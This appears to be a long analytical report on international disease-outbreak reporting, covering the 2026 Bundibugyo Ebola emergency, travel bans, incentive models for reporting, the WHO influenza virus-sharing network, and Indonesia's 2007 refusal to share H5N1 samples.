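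A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, also missed the virus when it checked 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, which cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. According to WHO (2026), four health workers in Mongbwalu had died within four days, and fighting in the province was delaying the transport of samples. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Congolese government hid the outbreak. It apparently did not know about it, and even an honest government cannot report an outbreak that its clinics have not recognised.

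Once the laboratory had a result, WHO raised the alarm faster than it ever had. Tedros declared the PHEIC two days after the DRC announced the outbreak, and WHO (2026) noted that no Director-General had done so before without first calling an Emergency Committee. Article 12 allows this because, if the affected governments agree that the event is an emergency, the committee's task is to advise on recommendations. Tedros had consulted both health ministers, and in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) he thanked the two countries for their "frankness". When he made the declaration, WHO was still following up with both Focal Points on the official notification.

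The early alarm did not contain the epidemic. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Two weeks later WHO put the figures at 12,550 and 6,209. Responders have faced rebel threats, strikes by unpaid health workers and rumours that Ebola does not exist. In August, 60% to 70% of new patients had not been monitored as contacts. Kenya and Nigeria had also confirmed cases by November, though neither was still reporting new ones.

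The Emergency Committee met again in August and November, and both times Tedros concluded that the PHEIC should continue. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that in August he also decided that the epidemic was still not a pandemic emergency. Ebola kills about half of the patients with a confirmed infection, but that designation depends largely on how widely a disease spreads. People catch Ebola from body fluids and contaminated objects, not through the air, so WHO rated the global risk as low.

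### Mpox and the late alarm

The DRC was also at the centre of two earlier emergencies over mpox. On 30 October 2026 the Independent Panel published *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a report on how a virus that had caused sporadic outbreaks in Africa for more than 50 years came to affect 82 countries. Cullinan (2026) covered the launch in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*. After the first PHEIC, in 2022, wealthy countries vaccinated their own people, while the DRC had no vaccine. Case numbers there rose in 2023, and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. Els Torreele, who wrote the report, said that "a lot of alarm bells were ringing, but nobody was really listening" until WHO declared a second PHEIC in August 2024.

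Clark and Torreele conclude that a declaration is a sign of failure, and that money would do more good in local clinics that can stop an outbreak where it starts. The dates of the Bundibugyo outbreak support this, since most of the delay came before anyone outside Ituri had heard of the illness. Torreele still wants WHO to call out epidemics that are out of control. The panel's evidence does more to undermine a different assumption, that an alarm brings help to the country that needs it most. In 2022 it largely did not, and a health minister who remembers this has one less reason to report the next outbreak.

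### What other countries may do, and what they do

Article 43 of the IHR allows a government to go beyond WHO's recommendations, for example by refusing entry to travellers. The measure must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect people equally well. A government that turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons. It must review the measure within three months.

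WHO can ask a government to reconsider its measures but cannot overrule it. The 2024 amendments did not tighten the conditions on these measures. They added only that the Director-General may help two governments talk if one objects to the other's measures.

Governments often ignore WHO's advice. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 states parties went further than WHO had advised during the West African epidemic. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the countries with widespread transmission. By 27 February 2020, 38 countries had told WHO about COVID-19 measures that significantly interfered with travel. This count excludes countries that took such measures without reporting them.

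The same thing happened in May 2026. WHO advised every country against closing its borders, saying that closures push travellers onto unmonitored paths. The next day the United States restricted visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, as Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reported. South Sudan had no confirmed case then or for at least nine days afterwards. By the end of the month several other governments had taken similar steps, according to Al Jazeera's *Ebola outbreak* (2026).

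WHO's statement that such measures "have no basis in science" does not hold for every disease. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) modelled the early spread of COVID-19 and estimated that travel restrictions cut the number of cases exported from China by nearly 80% until mid-February but slowed the epidemic inside China by only a few days. A few weeks of fewer imported cases can help a country that uses the time to prepare. The argument against bans is stronger for Ebola, because people spread it only once they have symptoms, so screening can find many of them, and because the DRC's borders are long and easy to cross on foot. Even a ban that protects the country imposing it makes the next government with an outbreak more reluctant to report it.

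### What Mexico, South Africa and Uganda paid

In April 2009 Mexico reported a new strain of influenza, H1N1, and closed schools and restaurants to slow it. WHO advised against border closures, but Argentina and Cuba suspended flights and China quarantined Mexican travellers. Several countries also banned pork from Mexico, although people could not catch the virus from properly cooked meat.

*The economic impact of H1N1 on Mexico's tourist and pork sectors* (Rassy and Smith, 2013) estimates from tourism and trade statistics that Mexico lost almost a million foreign visitors over five months, which cost it about $2.8 billion, and ended the year with a pork trade deficit of $27 million. The World Bank had promised about $205 million in loans.

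The tourism figure includes losses that government restrictions did not cause. Many tourists stayed away because they were afraid, and people were already travelling less in the 2009 recession. So a rule that stopped all flight bans would have saved Mexico only part of the money.

Health officials most often bring up South Africa's experience in 2021. On 24 November it told WHO about a new variant of SARS-CoV-2, which its scientists had found within about two weeks of the earliest known samples. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had halted flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The United States soon barred most foreign travellers from eight southern African countries, though only two of them, South Africa and Botswana, had found the variant. Dutch laboratories later discovered Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement,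 but the United States imposed no comparable ban on the Netherlands.

South African tourism associations estimated that their members lost close to a billion rand, about $60 million, in cancelled bookings within days. The scientist Tulio de Oliveira, who had helped find the variant, warned that his laboratories could run short of sequencing chemicals because the flights that carried them had stopped. The foreign ministry said, "Excellent science should be applauded and not punished." Britain lifted its ban after about three weeks and the United States after about five, when Omicron was already spreading widely in both countries.

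Uganda had a similar complaint in 2026. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* found that it had met all three 7-1-7 targets for the Ebola outbreak, detecting it in six days, notifying in less than one and completing the first response in two. By 8 July the country had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them infected in Uganda. Uganda protested against the air travel bans (The Standard, *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions*, 2026). Tedros also urged governments to lift them, warning that they could discourage countries from reporting openly (The Express Tribune, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026).

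Uganda, itself harmed by bans, closed its border with the DRC in late May, against the same WHO advice (PBS, *Uganda closes its border with Congo*). A government can suffer from bans and still find one politically useful when the threat comes from a neighboring country.

### Why governments impose barriers, and whether barriers delay reports

In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2017), the American political scientist Catherine Worsnop used statistics to study which governments imposed trade and travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and how quickly. Democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose barriers and the quickest to do so. Worsnop argues that these governments use barriers as political cover, because they have to face voters but cannot promise good hospitals. If she is right, scientific advice from WHO will not influence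 them much, because their reasons for imposing barriers are not mainly scientific.

*Provoking Barriers* (2017) argues that WHO's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over Ebola in August 2014 helped bring about the restrictions WHO advised against. This is difficult to prove, since the epidemic was growing quickly and would have frightened governments without any declaration. But some of WHO's advisers have shared the worry. In June 2019 the committee on the Ebola outbreak in the DRC declined for the third time to recommend a PHEIC, and its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, explained that there was little to gain from one and potentially a lot to lose. WHO declared one a month later, after a case in the city of Goma.

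In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop studied how long governments took to report outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that reports are slow partly because governments are unwilling to make them, in particular because they fear the economic consequences, and not only because of weak surveillance, the usual explanation in policy discussions. Her finding is consistent with the concerns of the minority of Focal Points who told Anema and colleagues that they worried about needless restrictions. However, she had to infer fear from a country's circumstances because it can't be observed directly, and her data omit outbreaks that governments hid successfully.

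### A simple rule for when a government reports

The forces in these cases fit into one comparison. A government that looks only at its own interests will report an outbreak when

R − H < D + p × F

- R is the loss it expects from other countries' restrictions and from frightened customers.
- H is the help it expects, such as money, experts or a share of vaccines.
- D is the extra damage at home if the outbreak spreads unchecked because the government kept quiet.
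- p is the chance that someone exposes the outbreak anyway.
- F is the penalty if that happens.

The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars. Suppose a government that reports an outbreak expects to lose 500 from restrictions and receive 50 in help, so reporting costs it 450. Silence would let the disease do 100 in extra damage. The government also sees a 40% chance of exposure, which would bring the same 500 in restrictions, only later, and cost 200 in lost trust. Silence therefore costs 100 + 0.4 × (500 + 200) = 380 on average, which is less than 450, so the government stays silent. Each of the other rows changes only one term.

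| Change from the starting case | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 380 | Stay silent |
| Restrictions fall from 500 to 300 | 250 | 380 | Report |
| Help rises from 50 to 150 | 350 | 380 | Report |
| Damage from spread rises from 100 to 200 | 450 | 480 | Report |
| Chance of exposure rises from 40% to 60% | 450 | 520 | Report |
| Penalty rises from 700 to 900 | 450 | 460 | Report |

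An extra 70 in help would make this government indifferent between reporting and staying silent, but the penalty would have to rise by 175 to have the same effect, because the government discounts the penalty by the chance of escaping it. It should discount promised help in the same way if it doubts that the help will come, as the DRC would have reason to after mpox. The IHR set no penalty, so F consists only of what other countries and investors choose to do.

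The rule leaves out damage to other countries. If the outbreak cost the rest of the world 10 billion dollars, no figure in the table would change. This omission is the basic reason for an international duty to report, and also why the duty alone is not enough.

The rule also explains some surprising choices. South Africa reported Omicron although it could expect heavy losses and little help. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found the variant and were putting sequences on GISAID, so it was almost certain to be exposed within days. South Africa's scientists also had a long habit of publishing quickly, which the rule leaves out. In Irkutsk, if Russia did have something to hide, the damage from spread was close to zero once the contacts stayed well, and without a sample nobody abroad could prove anything.

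Officials in a real government can also put off the decision each day to see whether the outbreak dies out by itself, and on most days nobody will expose them. Delay is therefore probably more common than permanent concealment, and the Chinese disclosures of 2003 and 2020 both look more like delay.

### The formal model

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, analysed the same decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. In their model, a government learns privately from an imperfect test that it may have an outbreak, and decides whether to disclose the result. Other countries then decide how much medical help to send and how severely to restrict trade. The simple rule treats the size of the restrictions as fixed, but in the model their size depends on what other countries believe, and those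 countries draw conclusions from silence as well as from reports.

Restrictions can encourage reporting if countries also impose them on governments that have reported nothing. Suppose that suspicious neighbours have already cost the invented government 150. A report now adds only 350 in new restrictions, or 300 after help. Exposure would cost 550 instead of 700, because some of the restrictions are already in place. Silence then costs 320, so the government reports. The American ban on South Sudan worked somewhat like this, since it gave the country less to lose by reporting a first case. But South Sudan lost access without having had an outbreak, and countries free of a disease would bear much of the cost of such a policy.

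Better tests do not necessarily produce more reports. If other countries know that a government's laboratories are unreliable, they may treat its report as a possible false alarm and react mildly. A report from excellent laboratories is convincing, so the reaction is harsher. This closely fits South Africa's complaint that it was being punished for the quality of its science. Laboratories are still worth funding, because a government without them would not have known about Omicron, but the harsher reaction is a reason to compensate countries for their losses from reporting as well as pay for equipment.

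Unofficial sources such as ProMED are less likely to discourage a government from disclosing an outbreak, because the government does not control them. They raise the chance that a concealed outbreak will be exposed without adding to the harm a government suffers from reporting one officially.

A model can only show that these effects are possible. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) provides better evidence by examining whether 54 African countries reported meningitis to WHO between 1966 and 2002, a period in which two events changed their incentives. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, which made a reputation for meningitis more damaging to a country. Reporting fell, especially among countries that had earlier reported few cases. After a large epidemic in 1996, international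 organisations set up a system to supply vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and more of the countries that had previously reported none began reporting.

The researchers compared each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between rich and poor or open and secretive governments cannot explain the pattern. Other changes in the same years could explain it, such as better laboratories in the late 1990s or the size of the 1996 epidemic. Still, reporting moved in the direction the rule predicts both times, and the second time it rose without any new penalty for not reporting.

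## How the influenza network moves viruses between rival states

Laboratories in rival states have exchanged ordinary flu viruses since 1952 through GISRS, WHO's influenza network. The exchange has continued through the Cold War and, so far, the American withdrawal from WHO. A government that reports a new disease may lose tourists and exports, but it loses almost nothing by sharing an ordinary flu virus, because every country has influenza every year and countries don't close their borders over it. The exchange has been much less dependable for new and dangerous strains.

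### One virus, from Darwin to a vaccine

Manufacturers who grow flu vaccine in eggs used a virus like A/Darwin/1454/2025 for this winter's northern hemisphere shots. The name gives the virus type, the place where the sample was taken, the laboratory's serial number and the year.

The process begins in a clinic, where a doctor or nurse swabs a patient with flu symptoms. According to WHO's *Post-presser links* (2026), the network tests 10 to 12 million samples a year and has 165 member institutions in 138 countries, areas and territories. Most members are national influenza centres, laboratories that governments nominate and WHO recognises. Whiteman's *The Fate of Flu* (2025), a report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, put their number at 152, and five more joined in Africa during 2025.

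National centres identify which kind of flu patients have and enter their totals in FluNet, WHO's shared database. WHO summarises the numbers in a public bulletin. *Global Respiratory Virus Activity* (2026), the 587th update, reported that fewer than 10% of flu tests worldwide were positive in the second week of July. Together, the national centres also send about 20,000 selected samples a year for closer study.

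These samples go to WHO collaborating centres, the network's most advanced laboratories. In April 2026 there were seven, two in the United States and one each in Australia, Britain, China, Japan and Russia. According to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), laboratories in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong had just received the same status or were about to.

The centre in Melbourne received 13,817 samples from 22 countries in 2025, 85% of them from Australia (Varsani, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Report on influenza viruses received and tested*). Staff first try to grow the virus in dog kidney cells, which worked for two thirds of the samples they tried. Then they test whether the current vaccine still matches the virus.

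The test works because flu viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that recognise a virus stop it from doing so. The scientists take blood serum from ferrets that have recovered from an infection with the vaccine virus, and dilute it to find the lowest concentration that still prevents clumping. If the serum has to be more than four times as concentrated to stop the new virus as to stop the vaccine virus, they count the two viruses as different. In 2025 more than 99% of viruses of one common subtype, H1N1, still matched the vaccine, as did 98% of influenza B viruses, but only 43% of H3N2 viruses did.

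The Melbourne laboratory sequenced a key surface gene from 5,236 viruses. But the ferret test needs live virus, so couriers still carry frozen tubes of it between countries.

In February and September, WHO gathers scientists from the collaborating centres and other laboratories to compare results. The September meeting also includes specialists in animal influenza, because the experts review bird and pig viruses that could start a pandemic (WHO, 2026). The experts recommend viruses for the next vaccine, and each country's regulator decides whether to follow the advice. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) named the Darwin virus on 27 February.

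Regulators require manufacturers to start from a candidate vaccine virus that a laboratory has grown from a patient's sample directly in eggs or in an approved line of cells. In Melbourne, staff inject the sample into a fertilised hen's egg, keep it warm for about three days and transfer the virus from egg to egg until it grows well. They begin this before the meeting because a virus that factories can't grow is of little use for making vaccine. Laboratories in the network then supply manufacturers with the candidate virus and the chemicals for measuring the strength of each batch. Production takes most of the remaining months before the flu season.

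The schedule works well when the virus changes gradually. The Darwin virus belongs to subclade K, a new branch of H3N2 that appeared in July and August 2025, after manufacturers had settled that winter's northern vaccine. Subclade K also appeared too late for the 2026 southern vaccine, as the Canadian researcher Danuta Skowronski explained in *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. Although every part of the network worked as intended, more than a year passed between the first subclade K infections and the first vaccine designed for them.

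### Why members keep sending viruses

When deciding whether to report an outbreak, a government weighs the help it would get against the loss from other countries' restrictions. For seasonal flu, the loss is about zero and the help is substantial. Next winter's main strain may come from anywhere, so a country that studied only its own viruses would be guessing which strain to vaccinate against. The exchange is also continuous, so a government that held back samples this year would have worse information when choosing its next vaccine.

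The collaborating centres need less trust in one another because they use similar ferret tests and compare their results with the same reference viruses. If a laboratory in Beijing finds that a virus no longer matches the vaccine, scientists in London or Atlanta can ask for the virus and repeat the test. By contrast, nobody outside Russia had a sample from Irkutsk, so WHO could only ask questions.

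The network also has no single headquarters laboratory that a rival would have to accept. China, Russia and the United States all have collaborating centres. WHO found that being a collaborating centre raised a laboratory's standing at home and made it easier to win money from its own government.

Mutual need does not fully explain why countries share viruses, though. Many poorer countries buy little seasonal vaccine, so they gain little when it better matches the circulating strains. In return for sharing, they have received training, test materials and free shipping, and the United States paid for much of it. In 2004 the US CDC offered funding and training to nine countries, on condition that each had a national influenza centre and had therefore agreed to share viruses through WHO. Whiteman writes that by 2022 the programme had helped more than 70 countries. A country that considers its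 reward too small may stop sending samples, as Indonesia did with its bird flu viruses.

### The Cold War record

The network began with large gaps. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of WHO in 1949 and 1950. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, so WHO listed them as inactive members. It let them return in the second half of the 1950s after token payments towards their arrears. The People's Republic of China remained outside until 1972 because the government in Taiwan held China's seat.

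The gap in China mattered most, because two pandemics apparently started there. In 1957 a new influenza virus had spread across much of the country by mid-March, but WHO heard of it only in early May, from Singapore. The American virologist Maurice Hilleman had already read a newspaper story about crowds of sick people in Hong Kong and asked the US military for a sample. In 1968 the first public sign was again a newspaper report from Hong Kong, about illness in south-eastern China, according to a reconstruction of the epidemic in WHO's Bulletin (Cockburn, Delon and Ferreira, 1969). A Hong Kong laboratory isolated the virus within days and sent it to London.

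The Soviet Union and China had both joined the network by late 1977, when the Soviet Union reported an H1N1 virus of a kind that had disappeared 20 years earlier. Soviet scientists supplied samples to Western laboratories, and manufacturers put the virus, A/USSR/77, into the American vaccine for the following winter. China was slower to report the virus. Kung, Jen and colleagues (1978) wrote in WHO's Bulletin that it had been circulating in northern China since May 1977, half a year before the Soviet report.

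The names of later vaccine viruses show how ordinary the exchange became. The American vaccine of 1987–88 included A/Leningrad/360/86. The next year's included one virus from Sichuan and another from Taiwan, contributed by rival governments that disagreed about who ruled China. This is good evidence that routine sharing can continue between hostile governments once both are members of the network. The early warnings of those decades, however, came mostly from newspapers, Hong Kong and military doctors.

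### American support for China's influenza centre

After SARS, the United States helped China build a much stronger influenza laboratory. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019), written by scientists from both countries, describes the work. From 2004 the US CDC funded agreements with the Chinese National Influenza Center in Beijing. American specialists helped train more than 2,500 Chinese public health staff in laboratory work and outbreak investigation. By 2014 the Chinese system had 408 laboratories and regularly received samples from 554 hospitals.

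In 2010 WHO made the Beijing laboratory a collaborating centre. China then received viruses from other countries, tested them and helped choose the world's vaccine strains. The participants wrote this history and had reason to present it as a success, but the growth of the Chinese system is not in doubt.

The United States also gained from the arrangement. New flu viruses often appear in China, where many people live close to poultry and pigs, and American vaccine makers needed early access to them. Both countries benefited every year, and neither had to reveal much about anything except influenza.

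### H7N9, shared and then withheld

In February and March 2013 three people in eastern China fell severely ill with H7N9, a bird flu virus that doctors had never seen in humans. The Beijing centre identified it at the end of March. On 31 March China notified WHO and published the sequences on the GISAID database. A live virus reached the CDC in Atlanta on 11 April. By then American laboratories were using the sequences to design tests and build vaccine candidates.

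Nature reported some weeks later that the Chinese scientists were upset about foreign researchers rushing to publish papers based on their data. Still, the response differed sharply from the one to SARS ten years earlier. This time China had a laboratory that could recognise a new virus in days, and its staff knew the people abroad who would want it. About 40 days had passed since the first patient fell ill, but most of that time was spent recognising three scattered cases.

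H7N9 came back each winter, and the fifth wave, in 2016–17, was by far the largest, with 766 known human infections. Some of the viruses had changed, so older vaccine candidates matched them poorly. In August 2018 The New York Times reported that China had failed to supply samples for more than a year, despite repeated requests from American officials and researchers. China's foreign ministry rejected the report and said that China had shared H7N9 material and information with WHO and other countries.

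Both accounts may be partly true. Chinese scientists had published sequences, which laboratories can use to build vaccine candidates. The CDC also had a 2017 virus from a patient in Hong Kong, which it used to assess the pandemic risk. But it would have lacked a range of recent viruses from mainland patients, which it needed to check for drug resistance and to see whether the virus was adapting to people.

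The tariff dispute cannot explain why requests from 2017 had gone unanswered. It was at its height when the story appeared, but American tariffs on Chinese goods began in earnest only in 2018. China's new status as host of a WHO collaborating centre may have mattered more. Under the PIP Framework, WHO's 2011 agreement on sharing pandemic flu viruses, a country chooses which collaborating centre receives its samples, and China could now choose the one in Beijing. American support had helped China develop the capacity to analyse its viruses without relying on the centre in Atlanta.

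The delay did little visible harm. China began vaccinating poultry against H7 viruses in September 2017, and only a few people caught H7N9 the following winter. If the virus had begun to spread between people in early 2017, American and European laboratories would have started with less material than they had in 2013.

### The American break with WHO

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The administration then told CDC officials to stop communicating with WHO. In February CIDRAP reported that WHO had heard nothing from CDC since 24 January and that American influenza data were no longer arriving in FluNet.

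The United States did keep notifying WHO under the International Health Regulations when people caught new kinds of influenza, including a pig virus in Iowa and a case of H5 bird flu. On the first day of that month's vaccine meeting, the CDC confirmed that it and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, would take part after all.

Technical cooperation continued during the notice year. In October 2025, Rebecca Kondor of the CDC presented WHO's choices for the next Southern Hemisphere flu vaccine to the FDA's advisers. One of the chosen viruses came from Missouri. Her slides, *Global Influenza Virus Surveillance and Characterization* (Kondor, 2025), include test results from the Atlanta centre, some of them taken from a WHO briefing.

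When the US government declared its withdrawal from WHO complete on 22 January 2026, the CDC said it would have only limited dealings with WHO, to carry out the exit. WHO put the unpaid US dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, a doctors' association, warned that the country would no longer participate in GISRS.

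Five weeks later, about 50 flu scientists met in Istanbul to choose the next Northern Hemisphere flu vaccine, and CDC staff joined by video. The U.S. health department told the American radio network NPR that the staff would share data and expertise but that this "does not change the U.S. position on withdrawing from the WHO" (NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026)).

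A month after the United States left WHO, Richard Webby joined the organisation's officials at the press conference following the meeting to help explain human cases of bird flu in China. He directs the collaborating centre at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, which specialises in animal influenza. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant* quotes his figure of 14 recent human infections with H9N2 in China. The experts recommended a new vaccine candidate against that virus.

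### What the break cost

Figures exist only for the CDC's own losses. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the agency's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases until he resigned in August 2025, gave them to NPR. From February to July 2025 the CDC received 427 foreign samples from 12 countries, 60% fewer samples and 65% fewer countries than in the same months of 2024. By the end of August it had received two candidate vaccine viruses from the network instead of the usual dozen or so (NPR's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025)).

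Daskalakis's percentages imply that about 640 samples were missing, out of the roughly 20,000 the network normally shares in a year. That is a large loss for Atlanta, but a small one for the world if the samples went to other centres instead. Daskalakis had just left in protest and is not a neutral witness, but the CDC did not respond when NPR asked about the figures.

Shipments to the other centres fell too. WHO normally pays to fly many samples abroad, and its fund for this shrank when American money stopped. WHO officials were asked in 2025 how large the fall was but declined to say. In February 2026 Wenqing Zhang, who heads WHO's work on respiratory threats, acknowledged that shipments had dropped during 2025 but told reporters that laboratories had ended up sharing more viruses than before. Several rich countries had paid for their own shipments, which left WHO's money for poorer countries.

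WHO gave no figures for the recovery, and it has an interest in showing that it can manage without its largest funder. Daniel Jernigan, another senior CDC official who resigned in August 2025, told NPR that the rise did not mean things were back to normal. A better check would be the number of samples each centre received from each country, before and after. The Melbourne report gives these numbers for one centre in one year, and most of that centre's samples were domestic.

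Jernigan also worried that scientists from other countries would have little reason to pick viruses that mattered to Americans. So far they have continued to pick such viruses. The February recommendation kept the Missouri virus and added one from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed. In September the experts chose the same viruses for the southern hemisphere, as CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reported. A loss of American influence may take longer to show, since all the viruses date from 2025.

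For influenza, direct ties with individual countries would be a poor substitute for WHO. The US Defense Department runs its own international surveillance, but Whiteman notes that it covers fewer places than GISRS and that the department described it as an addition to WHO's work. CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors* reported that CDC had closed its offices in Angola and South Sudan and would soon close the one in Zimbabwe. Those offices would have requested samples, so closing them makes it hard to get samples directly from those countries.

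### Routine exchange and emergencies

Seasonal flu sharing has a strong record. Hostile governments kept exchanging viruses for decades, and the US government returned to the vaccine meeting each time even after publicly breaking with WHO. The problems in 2025 came mostly from a lack of money for shipping and an order to stop communicating, and other countries could partly make up for both. Politicians can disrupt an exchange run by scientists, as when one memo silenced the CDC within days, but they also had a reason to keep it going because they wanted a vaccine that worked.

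Sharing has been less consistent in emergencies. A new virus can disrupt a country's trade, and a sample of it can give one country's vaccine makers a head start, so decisions about it move from laboratory directors to ministers. China's influenza centre belongs to the China CDC institute that had the SARS-CoV-2 genome on 3 January 2020. In 2013 the institute's scientists published a new virus within days of identifying it. In 2020, with the same skills and foreign contacts, they waited nine days to publish the genome because of government orders.

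Routine exchange probably did make the H7N9 response of 2013 faster, because it had funded the laboratory and introduced the people involved to each other. It could not guarantee the same response in 2017 or 2020. Russia is another reason not to read too much into good routine relations, since its collaborating centre, Vector, belongs to Rospotrebnadzor, the agency that did not give WHO a diagnosis in the Irkutsk case.

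By contrast, in early 2025 the United States stopped sharing the routine flu data it had supplied voluntarily but continued to make the urgent reports that the IHR required. The legal duty may explain the difference. But those reports concerned a few people whose infections the American authorities were already announcing at home, so reporting them was easy and doesn't show whether the United States would report an outbreak it wanted to hide.

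## Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples, and the bargain over benefits

For half a century, countries sent flu viruses to WHO's network with no specific promise of anything in return. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that many experts feared would start a pandemic, and asked for a share of what others made from them. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework of 2011, and governments are now trying to agree on a similar bargain for other pathogens.

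### The cases, the vaccine and the halt

A US Navy laboratory in Jakarta detected Indonesia's first human case of H5N1 in 2005, according to *History of scrub typhus in Indonesia*. *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018) reports that by December 2007 the country had recorded 116 cases, more than any other, and 81% of the patients had died. Hospitals sent samples from suspected patients to a reference laboratory in Jakarta, and Indonesia passed viruses on to WHO's collaborating centres abroad.

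Indonesian officials gradually learned that foreign scientists had presented analyses of the country's H5N1 viruses without the government's knowledge. They also learned that the sequences had gone into a database at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which only a few research groups could open. Indonesia first responded by making the data more open, allowing the release of its H5N1 sequences on GenBank in August 2006.

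Then the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company, CSL, was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified H5N1 viruses from its network without the consent of the countries that supplied them (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). Some of the applicants were laboratories in that network, according to *Indonesia fights to change WHO rules on flu vaccines*, by the campaign group GRAIN.

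The halt became public in February 2007. Indonesia was then pursuing a deal with the American company Baxter, which would use the samples to develop a vaccine for the country, as Fidler (2007) described in *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*. Supari objected to companies profiting from Indonesia's viruses, but her ministry was using the same viruses to bargain with a company. These positions are consistent if her complaint was that Indonesia had no say in how its viruses were used and no share of the benefits, and most of her later demands fit that reading.

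### A year of partial sharing

In late March 2007, after a two-day meeting in Jakarta, Indonesia agreed to resume sending viruses and WHO agreed to seek access to vaccines for developing countries, according to FDAnews' *Indonesia to Continue Supplying Bird Flu Virus Samples to WHO*. The same week, health ministers from 18 Asia-Pacific countries backed the call for better vaccine access in the Jakarta Declaration (Malaysiakini, *Furthering the common good*). The United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build up vaccine production and a stockpile.

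WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007) reported that by August WHO had received only three specimens from Indonesia since May, and that those that reached its collaborating laboratory in Japan in May contained only fragments of the virus. Fragments can show that a patient had H5N1, but laboratories cannot grow the virus from them.

In September Indonesia sent samples from two people who had died in Bali. Governments failed to settle the matter at a November meeting in Geneva, but they acknowledged a "breakdown of trust" in the network, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*. Sharing resumed in February 2008. Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* cited a report in The Guardian that President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono had reacted to Supari's public accusation that the United States was misusing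 the samples. If so, the minister had gone further than her president wanted.

Indonesia presented its position as conditional sharing rather than a flat refusal. The government said it would send H5N1 samples to anyone who accepted a material transfer agreement, agreed not to use them commercially and offered benefits for pandemic preparedness (The Jakarta Post, 2008). It had sent some in 2007 to parties that accepted. WHO could not easily accept these terms because its influenza network existed to pass viruses on to vaccine makers.

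### The case for viral sovereignty

Supari's claim became known as viral sovereignty, the idea that a state owns the viruses found on its territory and may decide who gets them. Her critics did much to spread the phrase, especially the former American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the writer Laurie Garrett, who attacked the idea in The Washington Post in August 2008.

Indonesia took its legal argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty meant partly to stop foreign companies from taking plants and other organisms out of poor countries and patenting what they made from them. Under the convention, governments control access to their genetic resources, and users must get a government's informed consent and agree on terms with it. The convention's definition of genetic material includes microbes.

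Indonesia's economic argument was that poor countries supplied viruses for free, companies in rich countries made vaccines from them, and the suppliers could not afford the vaccines. In *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007), a WHO official called the ordinary flu vaccine market a "north-north process". At the time, factories could make only about 350 million doses of seasonal vaccine a year for more than six billion people, so most of the world would have had no vaccine in the first months of a pandemic. Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* argues that rich countries made matters worse by treating flu as a security threat and rushing to stockpile scarce drugs and vaccines, which showed poorer governments who would get them first.

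Supari told Nature that the WHO system was "obviously unfair and opaque" (Butler (2007), in *Q&A*). In May 2008 she said that 112 countries in the Non-Aligned Movement had supported her, though the figure is her own (CIDRAP's *Indonesia claims wide support for virus-sharing stance* (2008)).

Fidler makes the best argument against the legal claim. He argues that the convention protects resources a country has conserved and cultivated, but H5N1 invaded Indonesia, nobody there had cultivated it, and the government was trying to get rid of it. Under the convention, value is supposed to come from conservation, whereas the virus is useful to humanity mainly because laboratories share it widely. The convention's members had discussed bird flu only as a threat to wildlife.

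This argument has held up less well than the rest of his analysis. The Nagoya Protocol, which governments added to the convention in 2010, requires them to pay due regard to health emergencies when they write their access rules. That requirement would make little sense if the treaty did not cover pathogens. Indonesia's claim that it could set conditions was plausible in 2007 and is stronger now.

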